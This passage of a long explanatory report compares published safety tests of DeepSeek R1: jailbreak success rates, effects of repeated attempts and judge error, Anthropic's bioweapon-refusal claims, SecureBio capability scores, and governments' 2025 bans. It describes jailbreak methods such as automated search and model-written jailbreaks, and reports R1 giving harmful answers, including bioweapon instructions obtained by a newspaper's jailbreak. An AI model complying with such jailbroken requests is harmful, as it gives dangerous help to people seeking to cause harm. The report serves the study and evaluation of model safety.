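| Zhou and colleagues, 377 requests about cyberattacks | No | 93% | 85% |
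| Marjanović and colleagues, 200 HarmBench requests | Yes | 73% | 66% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 810 requests | Yes | 74% | 85% |

Without jailbreaks, R1 did worse than V3 in four of these six tests but clearly better on AIR-Bench, the largest. With jailbreaks, R1 did better in Zhou's test and also in Ying's, where V3's rate of unsafe answers was often 95% to 100% and R1's was typically 80% to 95%. Marjanović's team found R1 worse with jailbreaks, but with 200 requests the 6.5-point gap could be chance. R1 was therefore less safe than V3 on some subjects when people asked plainly, and there is no good evidence that it was easier to jailbreak. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found similar results for updated versions of the two models on plain requests, at 30.0% for R1 and 30.8% for V3.

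Ying and colleagues attributed R1's higher rates to its visible reasoning, but they did not test R1 with the reasoning removed. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 and its distilled versions gave safer responses when made to answer without reasoning first. Forcing the models to reason for much longer also made their responses safer, so reasoning is not harmful in itself. The improvement from removing reasoning is also hard to interpret because the team scored the reasoning and the answer together, and a response without reasoning contains less text that could be unsafe.

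### How the same name got 12% and 100%

The Spanish and Cisco tests differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Arrieta and colleagues | Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Distilled version with 70 billion weights | R1, size not stated |
| Requests | 1,260, written by a program | 50, drawn from HarmBench |
| Attack | Varied style and persuasion, fixed in advance | Automated search for a jailbreak |
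| Attempts per request | One | 240 in the search's standard settings |
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0 |
| Judge | GPT-3.5, then people checked answers not marked safe | Automatic check for refusals, then people verified jailbreaks |
| Unsafe, R1 | 12% | 100% |
| Unsafe, GPT-4o | 6% | 86% |

The last row suggests that most of the jump has little to do with DeepSeek. In an earlier study, the Spanish team had put the same 1,260 requests to GPT-4o, and the automatic judge marked 79 answers as unsafe. GPT-4o's rate therefore rose by nearly as many points as R1's, which went from 12% to 100%.

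Differences in the attacks probably explain most of the gap between the figures. Marjanović's team and Cisco apparently drew on the same pool of 200 HarmBench requests, which makes their results easier to compare than most. In the team's tests, R1 gave harmful answers to 30% of the requests in plain form and to 72.5% after the team added jailbreaks that R1 had written. Cisco's search, which could make repeated attempts, got harmful answers to 100% of its sample of 50 requests.

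Repeated attempts raise the rate even without a jailbreak. Jiang's team sent 60 plain requests to R1 five times each. Only 6.3% of the answers were unsafe, but 21.7% of the requests produced at least one unsafe answer. For an older, small Llama model, other researchers had reported a rate of 31% when they tried 160 plain requests once each. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each request 50 times, with a setting that made the answers more random, and got a rate of 83%.

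The version of the model is unlikely to explain why the figures differ, because the distilled model used in the Spanish test was usually less safe than the full R1. On StrongREJECT's plain requests, Jiang and colleagues found that 15.3% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 44.7% of the distilled model's. On AIR-Bench, Zhou's team found a smaller gap, with 48% of R1's responses unsafe and 54% of the distilled model's.

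Distillation did not always make the underlying Llama model less safe. Zhou and colleagues wrote that it did so in all their tests, but by their own figures jailbreaks succeeded against the distilled model 75% of the time and against the original Llama 82% of the time. China Unicom's researchers also got mixed results in a second paper, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). After distillation, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 87.43% to 82.58%, but its rate of harmful answers also fell, from 6.91% to 3.46%.

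**The judge** can move a figure in either direction. Jiang's team had people label 272 responses from reasoning models and compared four automatic judges with those labels. A search for refusal phrases agreed with the labels 70.2% of the time and Llama-Guard, the best of the four, 88.2%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for the resulting error. If a is the true share of unsafe answers, t the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

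t × a + f × (1 − a).

Suppose 12% of a model's answers are unsafe. A judge that flags 90% of the unsafe answers and 10% of the safe ones will give an unsafe rate of about 20%, while one that flags 70% of the unsafe answers and 2% of the safe ones will give about 10%.

Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because t and f can differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each model's answers are unsafe and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the measured rates of unsafe answers are 60% for one model and 46% for the other.

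Researchers testing R1 must also decide whether to judge its reasoning or only its answer. Jiang's team found that 22.4% of responses to StrongREJECT from R1 and its distilled versions combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. A judge that reads only the answer would count all of these as safe, even though the user can also see the reasoning.

**Language** made a large difference to R1's results, though it can't explain why the Spanish team's first figure differs from Cisco's, since both tests used English. Ying and colleagues reported an average gap of 21.7 points between English and Chinese. Nearly all of it came from R1, whose rate was about 40 points higher in English, while V3's was less than 4 points higher. This may help explain why China Unicom found so little harm. Marjanović's team noticed that R1 often wrote no reasoning when asked about cultural values in Chinese. If it did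 the same with risky questions, that would fit Jiang's finding that R1 was safer without reasoning, but nobody tested the connection.

Filters account for some of the remaining differences. The Spanish team tested o3-mini with a filter in place, and DeepSeek later published measurements of R1 with and without its filter.

### Which findings hold across the tests

R1 gave some unsafe answers in every one of these studies that used plain requests in English, and jailbreaks usually worked. The lowest success rate for jailbreaks was 37%, from Jiang's team, which used a fixed set of 250 jailbreaks. All three studies that compared the safety of R1 and o3-mini found o3-mini safer, although the gap in the hand-run test could be due to chance. In Zhou's simulated phishing conversations, where a model has to trick someone into giving up information, R1 took part every time and o3-mini in 5% of cases.

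R1's measured rate of unsafe answers and its rank among open-weight models both depend on the test method. On AIR-Bench, R1 and Llama 3.3 were nearly level, with 48% and 47% unsafe answers, but Llama did worse than R1 under jailbreaks. A test that uses only plain requests may reveal little about a model's resistance to attack. Gemma gave harmful answers to 1 in 200 plain requests, compared with 60 in 200 for R1, but with jailbreaks its rate rose to 73.0%, half a point above R1's. Cisco itself wrote in 2026 that success rates from single messages alone "may be an insufficient basis for safety and security decisions", after finding that longer conversations changed the models' ranking.

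### Oversight and released data

These teams worked in at least six countries, and no single body could have supervised them all. The Spanish researchers had funding from an EU programme, the Basque government and a Spanish ministry, any of which could have attached conditions to its grants. OpenAI could also have set terms, because it had given them early access to o3-mini through its safety testing programme. DeepSeek had no such leverage, because the researchers downloaded its model.

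The Chinese state owns China Unicom and issued the standard on which the company based its test. Ying's team worked mainly at Beihang University in Beijing and at a laboratory of the security company 360, with one member in Singapore. Zhou's team came from two campuses of the University of California and Cisco's research arm, and had funding from Cisco and Microsoft, so it was not fully independent of the security industry. Jiang's team came from the universities of Washington, Georgia and Chicago. Marjanović's team worked at McGill University and the Mila institute in Canada and at the University of Copenhagen.

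The researchers' universities could have overseen the work as employers, but university ethics boards mostly review research on human participants and would not normally examine a study that tests a model. Journals could have asked for changes, but usually only after the results were public. The reviewed version of the Thoughtology study, for example, discusses models released months after the team posted the first version.

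Most of the academic teams released more than the security firms had. Arrieta and colleagues published their test requests, both models' answers and the program that generated the requests, and Romero-Arjona and colleagues published their conversations. Marjanović and colleagues released code and model outputs, and included examples of working jailbreaks in their paper. Ying's team released its code. Jiang's team released a set of training examples for making reasoning models safer, and China Unicom's researchers put safety-trained versions of R1 and the distilled models online, which was possible only because the weights were open.

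Outsiders can use the downloadable files to recheck much of this work, including the 1,096 answers that the Spanish team did not read. Anyone who downloads the files can also get the requests that succeeded and the answers they produced.

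## What was said about biological weapons, and what was left out

The university teams released most of their requests and many of R1's answers. A correct answer about biological weapons could do more damage than one on almost any other subject. The most quoted finding about these weapons came from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude and competes with DeepSeek, which shared it in a few sentences in an interview and gave no data.

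### Amodei's statement

In early February 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. When Schneider asked if he wanted to say anything to DeepSeek, Amodei called its staff talented engineers and urged them to take the risks of AI seriously. He then described national security tests in which Anthropic checks whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that people cannot find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said that DeepSeek's model had performed the worst of nearly all the models Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" to stop it from giving out such information.

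His next sentence was "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." He was now talking about what any model of the time could do, rather than what DeepSeek's model would do. He added that models might become dangerous later that year or the year after, because their abilities were growing exponentially. Earlier in the interview, Amodei had said that a model's power matters most for security, and that a weak one is "not concerning either way", whether someone steals it or its developer gives it away.

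Only the first remark made the headlines. For example, Kowatek's repost of a TechCrunch report was titled *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’*, and the Chinese technology news site TMTPost published *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025).

### What an outsider could conclude

Amodei did not say whether Anthropic had tested R1, V3 or one of the distilled models, or whether it had used DeepSeek's hosted service or the downloaded weights. He also did not give the questions, the scores or the names of the models that had done better. Any of these details could change what the result means. If the other models were all hosted services with filters, a downloaded model without one would be likely to come last, and that would be a less serious finding than coming last among models with open weights.

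The result Amodei reported also does not match the test he described. The test measures whether a model can supply rare information, but he reported that the model did not refuse, and a model that never refuses could still get every answer wrong.

An outsider could therefore conclude that some DeepSeek model had readily tried to answer questions that Anthropic considered sensitive. The statement did not show that the answers were correct, or that they would have helped anyone more than a library would. Because R1's weights were public, other testers could check how often it refused, but they could not confirm that it was the worst without knowing what Anthropic had compared it with.

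### Enkrypt AI and the Wall Street Journal

Enkrypt AI had already reported in January that 13% of its test attacks obtained what it called CBRN content from R1 (the letters stand for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). It described R1 as 3.5 times as vulnerable as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's older Claude 3 Opus, and twice as vulnerable as GPT-4o. That implies rates of about 4% for the first two and 6.5% for GPT-4o. As with its other ratios, the company gave no sample size.

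The test also covered less than the label implies. Enkrypt AI described the requests as dealing with graduate-level chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, but did not say how many concerned biology. The one exchange it printed as an example explains established science.

Enkrypt AI rated the CBRN risk "high", but only 13% of its attacks in that category succeeded, far below the rates it reported for harmful content and insecure code. That result is also hard to reconcile with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". In the failed attacks, R1 may have refused, or may have given answers too poor for the judge to count. In the test by Marjanović's team, the rate for plain requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs was 46%.

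The Wall Street Journal also tested R1. *DeepSeek offers bioweapon, self-harm information* (Schechner, 2025), a Journal article that the Indian daily Mint reprinted on 10 February, reported that R1 was easier to jailbreak than ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The Journal's testers persuaded R1 to give instructions for a biological weapon attack. Kowatek's *DeepSeek’s R1 reportedly ‘more vulnerable’ to jailbreaking than other AI models*, another TechCrunch repost, reported that ChatGPT refused the same prompts.

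A single success does not show how often such attempts succeed, or whether the instructions would work. The Journal also drew on outside experts, but the examples that Tech Monitor attributed to them, from Unit 42, CalypsoAI and KELA, were on other subjects, so the biological example seems to come from the newspaper's own test.

Schechner wrote in the Journal that major developers' apps, including DeepSeek's, refuse direct requests to explain how to make weapons of mass destruction. If so, "absolutely no blocks" was not true of the app. If Anthropic tested the downloaded weights, DeepSeek's filter may explain the difference, but Anthropic has not said how it ran the test. Schechner could not reach DeepSeek for comment. He noted that it was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed a safety commitment with a government ministry in late 2024, including a pledge to test their models.

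### The figures Anthropic gave later

Over the next seven months Anthropic told the US government more. In a letter to the White House science office on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) said it had tested R1 and that the model had answered "most biological weaponization questions", even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. This is a weaker claim than "no blocks whatsoever". Anthropic also wrote that R1 did not show direct capabilities relevant to national security, which supported Amodei's second remark. The company was more worried about the abilities of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development.

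On 25 June, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy gave figures to a committee of the US House of Representatives. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) lists total scores from a set of tests related to pandemic pathogens. R1 scored about 17 out of 100, and R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update, scored about 22. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored about 50 and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 80. On most of Anthropic's other biological tests, R1-0528 did no better than a Claude model from October 2024.

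Clark mentioned one exception. On the hardest questions in one test about biological weaponization, both R1 models and the Claude models outperformed human experts, and R1 outperformed the newest Claude models. Clark gave no scores for these questions and did not say how the test treated refusals. If refusals counted as wrong answers, R1 could have come out ahead just by answering more often; otherwise, it was better at a small set of very difficult questions. The missing scores are unfortunate because Clark also told the committee that a model outscoring the leading American ones on Anthropic's tests would deserve attention as a matter of national security, and this was the only such result.

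The testimony also included Anthropic's test of refusals on 24 expert-level questions that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4 of them (17%), while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. With so few questions, the exact 95% intervals are wide, at about 5% to 37% for R1-0528 and 29% to 71% for the Claude model that refused 12. If R1-0528 and that Claude model were equally likely to refuse, a gap at least this large would occur only about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably real.

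The Claude models had still answered about half of the questions. Haley Stevens, a committee member, later asked Clark about R1 on the premise that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark (2025) repeated the counts in his reply of 10 September, in *Questions for the Record*. The counts do not fit her premise, but he did not correct it. He also wrote that the R1 models often complied with harmful requests but lacked capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks".

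Anthropic never published a count of refusals for the original R1, so the closest figure to Amodei's statement comes from a later version of the model, which did refuse some of the time.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, also measured R1-0528's knowledge. It worked with OpenAI, which was preparing to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared several other models with a version of gpt-oss altered to be as capable as possible in biology.

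They used four of SecureBio's tests. One covers the knowledge needed to work safely and successfully with certain pathogens, and another has 200 questions on common laboratory methods. The third has 101 text questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, taken from a larger test on which human experts average 22%. The last has 70 open questions about biology that only a few specialists know.

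On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing, so R1-0528 scored a little lower than o3. Wallace and colleagues showed the scores themselves only in a chart. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known biological threats.

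SecureBio's comparison puts R1-0528 much closer to the leading American models than Anthropic's figures do. On Anthropic's tests, it scored 22 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. The two results do not necessarily conflict, since the tests differ and R1-0528 could search the web in SecureBio's comparison. Several of the tests are private, so outsiders cannot find out how much of the difference comes from the questions.

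Both companies also had something to gain from their results. OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, and the release would look less risky if a model already available for download was nearly as capable. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips, and a large American lead suggested that the existing controls were working. Neither company was a neutral judge of DeepSeek's abilities, though that does not make either result wrong.

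Wallace and colleagues tested R1-0528 as released, although they had altered gpt-oss, and acknowledged that this underestimates what a determined attacker could get from R1-0528. They also pointed out that refusal tests miss this risk because those tests measure only the version the developer released. If R1 had refused all of Anthropic's questions, its refusals would have deterred casual users more than anyone with the skill to alter the model.

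### From refusals to uplift

The table lists the results in order of publication. Results from February 2025 and earlier come from refusal tests, and the first scores for biological ability appeared in June.

| Source | Date | Version | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI | January 2025 | R1 | Not stated | 13% of attacks obtained CBRN content |
| Amodei on ChinaTalk | February 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | "Absolutely no blocks whatsoever" |
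| Wall Street Journal, in Schechner | February 2025 | R1 | One published example | Jailbreak obtained instructions |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | R1 | Not stated | Answered "most" questions |
| Clark, ability | June 2025 | R1 and R1-0528 | Not stated | About 17 and 22 out of 100 |
| Clark, refusals | June 2025 | R1-0528 | 24 questions | Refused 4 |
| Wallace and colleagues | August 2025 | R1-0528 | Four SecureBio tests | About 3 to 5 points below the altered gpt-oss |

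The model that refuses least does not always give the most correct answers, so refusal rates and accuracy need to be read together. Suppose one model answers 20 of 24 questions and gets 22% of its answers right, while another answers only 12 but gets 80% right. The first gives about 4 correct answers and the second about 10, although the second refuses three times as often. If a jailbreak removed all of the second model's refusals, it would give about 19 correct answers. The example combines figures from different tests and assumes that the models are equally likely to refuse easy and hard questions, so these are not estimates for R1 and Claude.

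Correct answers on a test do not prove uplift, because someone can know the right answer and still fail in the laboratory. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's own account of its year, call it an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk. The research group Epoch AI found that models had quickly passed human experts and approached perfect scores on most of the multiple-choice tests in this field. It also found that the questions in one widely used test resembled a science quiz more than laboratory work.

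Measuring uplift requires a trial with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, listed only one, by Anthropic on its own model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Like DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI had no trial listed. Anthropic's trial measured only written plans and did not test R1.

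So there is decent evidence that R1 rarely refused, some evidence that it knew less than the best American models, and no direct evidence on whether it gave anyone uplift. Amodei's two remarks in February are consistent with this evidence. He warned about what would happen when a more capable model had equally weak safeguards. A former OpenAI researcher who had led the company's tests for dangerous capabilities raised the same worry in Lawfare, asking what would happen if a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" became widely available. The safeguards were still weak in 2026, when Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* that jailbreaks on such subjects succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro at least 98% of the time.

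### Two readings of the silence

Amodei may have said little because Anthropic voluntarily held back the hazardous part of its work. Its questions were about information that is hard to find, so publishing them would have shown readers what to look for, and publishing R1's answers might have given them the information itself. SecureBio also keeps several of its tests private, and reports of the Journal's test named the subject without repeating the instructions. In June, however, Clark gave a different reason for keeping Anthropic's tests private, which was to stop developers from preparing their models for them.

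Neither explains the other omissions. Naming the model, the comparison models, and the number of questions and refusals would have helped someone planning an attack very little, since Amodei had already told listeners that DeepSeek's model had no blocks. A simpler explanation is that he was answering an unscripted question in a podcast. But Anthropic could have published a short note afterwards, and it waited a month to name the model and more than four months to give any numbers.

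The other reading is that a competitor made a serious charge that nobody could check, while asking for a policy that would hurt the company it accused. In the same interview, Amodei called for a ban on selling China the H20, an NVIDIA chip still legal to export. He argued that chip controls could give American developers a lead of about two years, and that they could use perhaps six months of it to make their own models safe. Anthropic also asked for controls on the H20 in its March letter. In September, when Stevens asked how urgent the threat from models like R1 was and what Congress should do, Clark recommended keeping DeepSeek from the computing infrastructure it would need to overtake American developers. Chip controls might slow DeepSeek's progress, but they would not make its models refuse more requests.

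Some of what Amodei said fits badly with the idea that he was trying to frighten the public about DeepSeek. He also said that its model was not dangerous and that he would be happy for the company to copy Anthropic's safety methods, and he called the release of the weights mostly a red herring. In March, Anthropic asked the White House to preserve the government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and to give officials the means to test foreign and American models themselves. Such tests could have exposed a false claim about R1.

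The main charge, that R1 seldom refused such questions, is believable because testers with no stake in Anthropic also found its refusals weak. The claim that it was the worst of nearly all the models Anthropic had tested still rests on Amodei's word. He could have supported it in February without revealing anything hazardous. When Anthropic released refusal counts in June, it named the models and gave the number of questions without including any questions or answers.

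## What governments did in the first half of 2025

Any government that doubted Amodei's account could have downloaded R1 and tested it. But most authorities that acted on DeepSeek in the first half of 2025 were concerned with where the app sent users' data and whether officials should have it on their work devices. The official acts of those months do not support the common account that governments published jailbreak or weapons findings within weeks of R1's release. The clearest case of a government testing the model's answers was in South Korea, where the intelligence service asked it about kimchi, a traditional festival and a dispute over history.

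### Six months of orders, bans and warnings

Most of the dates in the table come from *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of what authorities around the world did about DeepSeek. The dates for Italy and Australia come from official documents (Christakis and Raj place the Australian ban three weeks too late). GDPR stands for General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law.

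| Date in 2025 | Authority | Act | Legal ground or stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | US Navy | Told personnel not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity" | Concerns about the model's origin and use | Device ban |
| 28 January | US Defense Information Systems Agency | Blocked DeepSeek on the Pentagon's unclassified network | Security of defence data | Device ban |
| 29 January | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Asked DeepSeek how it handled Irish users' data | Data protection | Data protection |
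| 30 January | Italy's data protection authority | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Data protection |
| 30 January | Administrators of the US House of Representatives | Told staff that DeepSeek was unauthorized for official use | Criminals using DeepSeek to spread malicious software | Device ban |
| 31 January | NASA | Barred staff from sharing agency data with DeepSeek or reaching it over agency networks | Security of agency data | Device ban |
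| Early February | Taiwan | Banned government departments from using the service | Security, censorship, data reaching China | Device ban |
| 3 February | Luxembourg's data protection authority | Advised the public against entering personal data | Unclear data handling, no EU representative | Warning |
| 4 February | Australia's Department of Home Affairs | Ordered government bodies to remove and block DeepSeek products | Protective Security Policy Framework | Device ban |
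| 7 February | Canada's chief information officer | Recommended that departments restrict the chatbot | Privacy | Device ban |
| 9 February | South Korea's National Intelligence Service | Published findings on data collection and on answers in three languages | Security | Warning, test of answers |
| 11 February | Governor of Virginia | Banned the app on state devices and networks | Code able to send login data to a Chinese state telecom company | Device ban |
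| 15 February | South Korea's privacy commission | Secured a pause in new downloads of the app | Personal Information Protection Act | Data protection |
| April | US House committee on China | Accused DeepSeek of sending data to China, censorship and copying US models | National security | Warning |
| 24 April | South Korea's privacy commission | Published inspection results and recommended corrections | Personal Information Protection Act | Data protection |
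| 21 May | Greece's data protection authority | Ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative | GDPR, Article 27 | Data protection |
| 27 June | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Asked Apple and Google to consider blocking the app | Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Data protection |

The reported reasons for these actions did not include jailbreak or weapons tests. The Navy acted three days before KELA published the first of the security firms' reports, so it could not have relied on them.

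### Italy's order and what it could reach

Data protection law gave European authorities their strongest powers over DeepSeek, and Italy used them first. On 28 January, the Italian data protection authority asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025, *IA*).

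DeepSeek replied the next day. According to the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, the companies wrote that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in.

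That brought DeepSeek under the GDPR, which covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it. The Garante found that DeepSeek had failed to answer its main questions. The privacy policy was available only in English, left out required information and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. DeepSeek also stored the data in China without the safeguards the law requires, and had no representative in the EU. The Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy immediately, while it continued to investigate. If they disobeyed, they risked fines and a criminal penalty under Italian law.

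All this took two days, but the order covered only DeepSeek's own processing of data. If an engineer in Milan had downloaded R1 a week earlier and was running it on a company server, the engineer's questions would not have gone to DeepSeek, so the Garante would have had no processing by DeepSeek to stop. The same was true of R1 on NVIDIA's computers. The order also did not address how R1 answered harmful requests, and it placed no duty on the people testing this.

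According to Christakis and Raj, the ban was still in force a year later, and DeepSeek was still offering its service in the rest of the world. They also cite a US government figure that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release. Downloads might have grown faster without the bans, but no order in the table required Hugging Face to remove the files.

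Data protection regulators can in principle act against a model as well as a service. Christakis and Raj note that South Korea's privacy commission had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, in a case about the payment service Kakao Pay. The Garante had also asked DeepSeek whether it trained on personal data taken from the web, so a similar order against R1 was at least conceivable. But that order would have bound only DeepSeek, and a separate one would have been needed against each other person who held a copy, in the country where they lived.

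### South Korea, Greece and Germany

DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea than with Italy. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent the company questions on 31 January and soon found that user data was going to other companies. The commission recommended a pause but did not order one. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek accepted the recommendation and acknowledged shortcomings in how it had considered Korean privacy law. The app left the local stores on 15 February, but people who already had it could keep using it.

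The commission released its inspection results on 24 April. It found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, and that one of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, had received the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek stopped new transfers of prompts on 10 April. Its terms excluded children under 14, but at launch it had no way of checking users' ages. The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already transferred and improve its security. If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of an official correction order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

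The app returned on 28 April. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* called the acceptance partial. Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek cooperated because the commission had a record of severe enforcement and because South Korea may have mattered more to the company commercially than any single European country. Korean users of the app gained protections, including a way to keep their prompts out of training. The changes did not affect copies of the R1 model that Koreans had downloaded in January, which still had the same weak refusals in May.

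Greece succeeded with a much narrower demand. On 21 May its authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and DeepSeek reported a week later that it had done so. The Garante had listed the lack of a representative as a failing almost four months earlier.

Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek on 6 May to withdraw its apps from the German stores or bring its data handling into line with the GDPR. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The notices were not binding, and both companies kept the app. Christakis and Raj doubt the legal argument behind the notices. The commissioner relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data out of the EU, but under European regulators' own guidance, these rules do not apply when a foreign company collects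 data directly from its users. Italy had avoided the problem by relying on the duty to keep data secure.

### Bans on official devices

A government can stop its own staff from using a product without showing that the company broke the law. In Australia, the secretary of the Department of Home Affairs can issue a direction on a security risk after considering technical advice, and government bodies must follow it. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists the DeepSeek direction of 4 February 2025 with similar ones on TikTok, from 2023, and the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, from later in February 2025. The secretary, Stephanie Foster, wrote that DeepSeek's products posed "an unacceptable level of security risk" (quoted in Dawn's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on govt devices*, 2025).

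Some of the American bans came after staff had started using the chatbot. Pentagon employees had used it for about two days before the network block, according to Christakis and Raj. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on 7 February to remove DeepSeek from all federal agencies' systems, but it had not passed by January 2026. Taiwan's reasons were slightly broader than most. It was worried about censorship as well as security, according to Rabiega, Laudani and Veyet (2026) in *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek*.

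These bans often did not cover downloaded weights. After the Australian direction, the state of Victoria issued its own *Administrative Guideline*, which exempts open-source language models that run on a government system, provided that the entire codebase is open to inspection and the agency takes suitable precautions. The guideline does not specify how the condition about code applies to a model whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights. India's finance ministry told staff on 29 January to avoid AI apps, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices. But its technology minister said India could host DeepSeek's model on its own servers after security checks.

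Victoria's exemption is good evidence that its rule was prompted by worry about data, because a model on a government's own servers sends nothing to China. A government worried about harmful answers would restrict the downloaded model rather than the app, since the download comes without DeepSeek's external filter. In August 2025, however, the University of Idaho followed US Department of Energy requirements and banned both the app and DeepSeek's downloadable models on devices that the department owned.

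The device bans came closer than the data protection orders to affecting people who test models. Virginia's order applied to public universities, so researchers there could not use the DeepSeek app on a university device or wireless network. The Montana attorney general's ban of 27 February covered companies seeking to do business with the state's justice department, though the department's own investigators could seek a waiver (Knudsen, 2025). Victoria also made an exception for law enforcement and regulators, who had to use a separate device. These rules could make testing less convenient for some people, but they did not prevent anyone from publishing a test.

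### Warnings to the public

Several authorities spoke directly to users, which Christakis and Raj consider unusual for data protection regulators. Poland's authority recommended "extreme caution" on 7 February, and Lithuania's advised people on 11 February to avoid the app or keep sensitive data out of it. The Dutch authority pointed out that users who uploaded other people's details might send that information to China without those people's knowledge. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called use of DeepSeek a "personal choice" for the public, but warned that data entered into it would go to China and be subject to Chinese law.

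As well as addressing the app, Luxembourg's authority gave non-binding advice against installing the model's files on computer systems. This was one of the few official statements in those months that addressed the downloaded model.

### Tests of the model's answers

South Korea's National Intelligence Service wrote to ministries on 3 February, urging them to take precautions, and published its findings on 9 February. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin*, the agency put the same questions to DeepSeek in Korean, English and Chinese. Asked in Korean where kimchi came from, the chatbot called it a food that embodied Korean culture and history. In English it said that kimchi was related to Korea, and in Chinese that it came from China. Its answers about the Dano festival and about a Chinese project on the history of China's northeast also changed with the language. ChatGPT and the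 Korean service CloverX each gave consistent answers across all three languages.

The service published three examples but did not say how many questions it had asked. Its test checked whether DeepSeek's answers on political and cultural subjects were consistent, so it resembles HiddenLayer's observation about Tiananmen Square more than it resembles any of the refusal tests. It did not show whether the model would help someone do harm. In a 2026 report, Estonia's foreign intelligence service was also concerned with propaganda in the model's answers.

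Even the findings on data were not all settled. The intelligence service said it had confirmed that DeepSeek collected users' typing patterns, which can identify a person. Oregon cited this practice as a reason for its ban on 12 February. DeepSeek later told the Korean privacy commission that it had never collected typing patterns, and that it had mentioned them in its privacy policy before deciding what to collect. Christakis and Raj attribute this account to the company and do not say whether the commission checked it.

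The US House committee on China published a longer examination of DeepSeek in April. It accused the company of passing Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and using restricted chips. For censorship, it used the 85% figure that Promptfoo had published in January. It also cited Cisco's post of 31 January, but only to support a statement about data going to China, and left out the 100% attack success rate that had made the post famous. The committee recommended that the federal government stop buying Chinese AI models and ban them from its devices.

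One state-owned body, China Unicom, published a test for harmful answers in February, but it acted as a company, and its paper was not an official finding.

In Britain, a member of the House of Lords asked the government on 12 February what assessment it had made of DeepSeek's risk to national security. Two weeks later, the minister replied in *National Security* (Vallance, 2025) that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, tests advanced systems "wherever they come from", whether open or closed. He did not say whether the institute had tested R1, and he gave no results. The institute may have tested the model privately, but no published British test of R1 is known from those months.

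The American counterpart, CAISI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, eight months after R1's release. The belief that governments reported jailbreaks within weeks may come from misdating that evaluation to the winter, or from confusing government bans with the security firms' reports that appeared at the same time.

The international network of AI safety institutes, a group of government testing bodies, could have organized a joint test of R1. Governments could also have used the AI summit in Paris in February to discuss a joint rule on publishing such tests. In their country-by-country account, Christakis and Raj record no joint test, no discussion of such a rule at the summit, and no test of R1 by an individual institute in the first half of the year. Their subject is regulation, so they may have missed technical work, or results that institutes shared only with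 one another.

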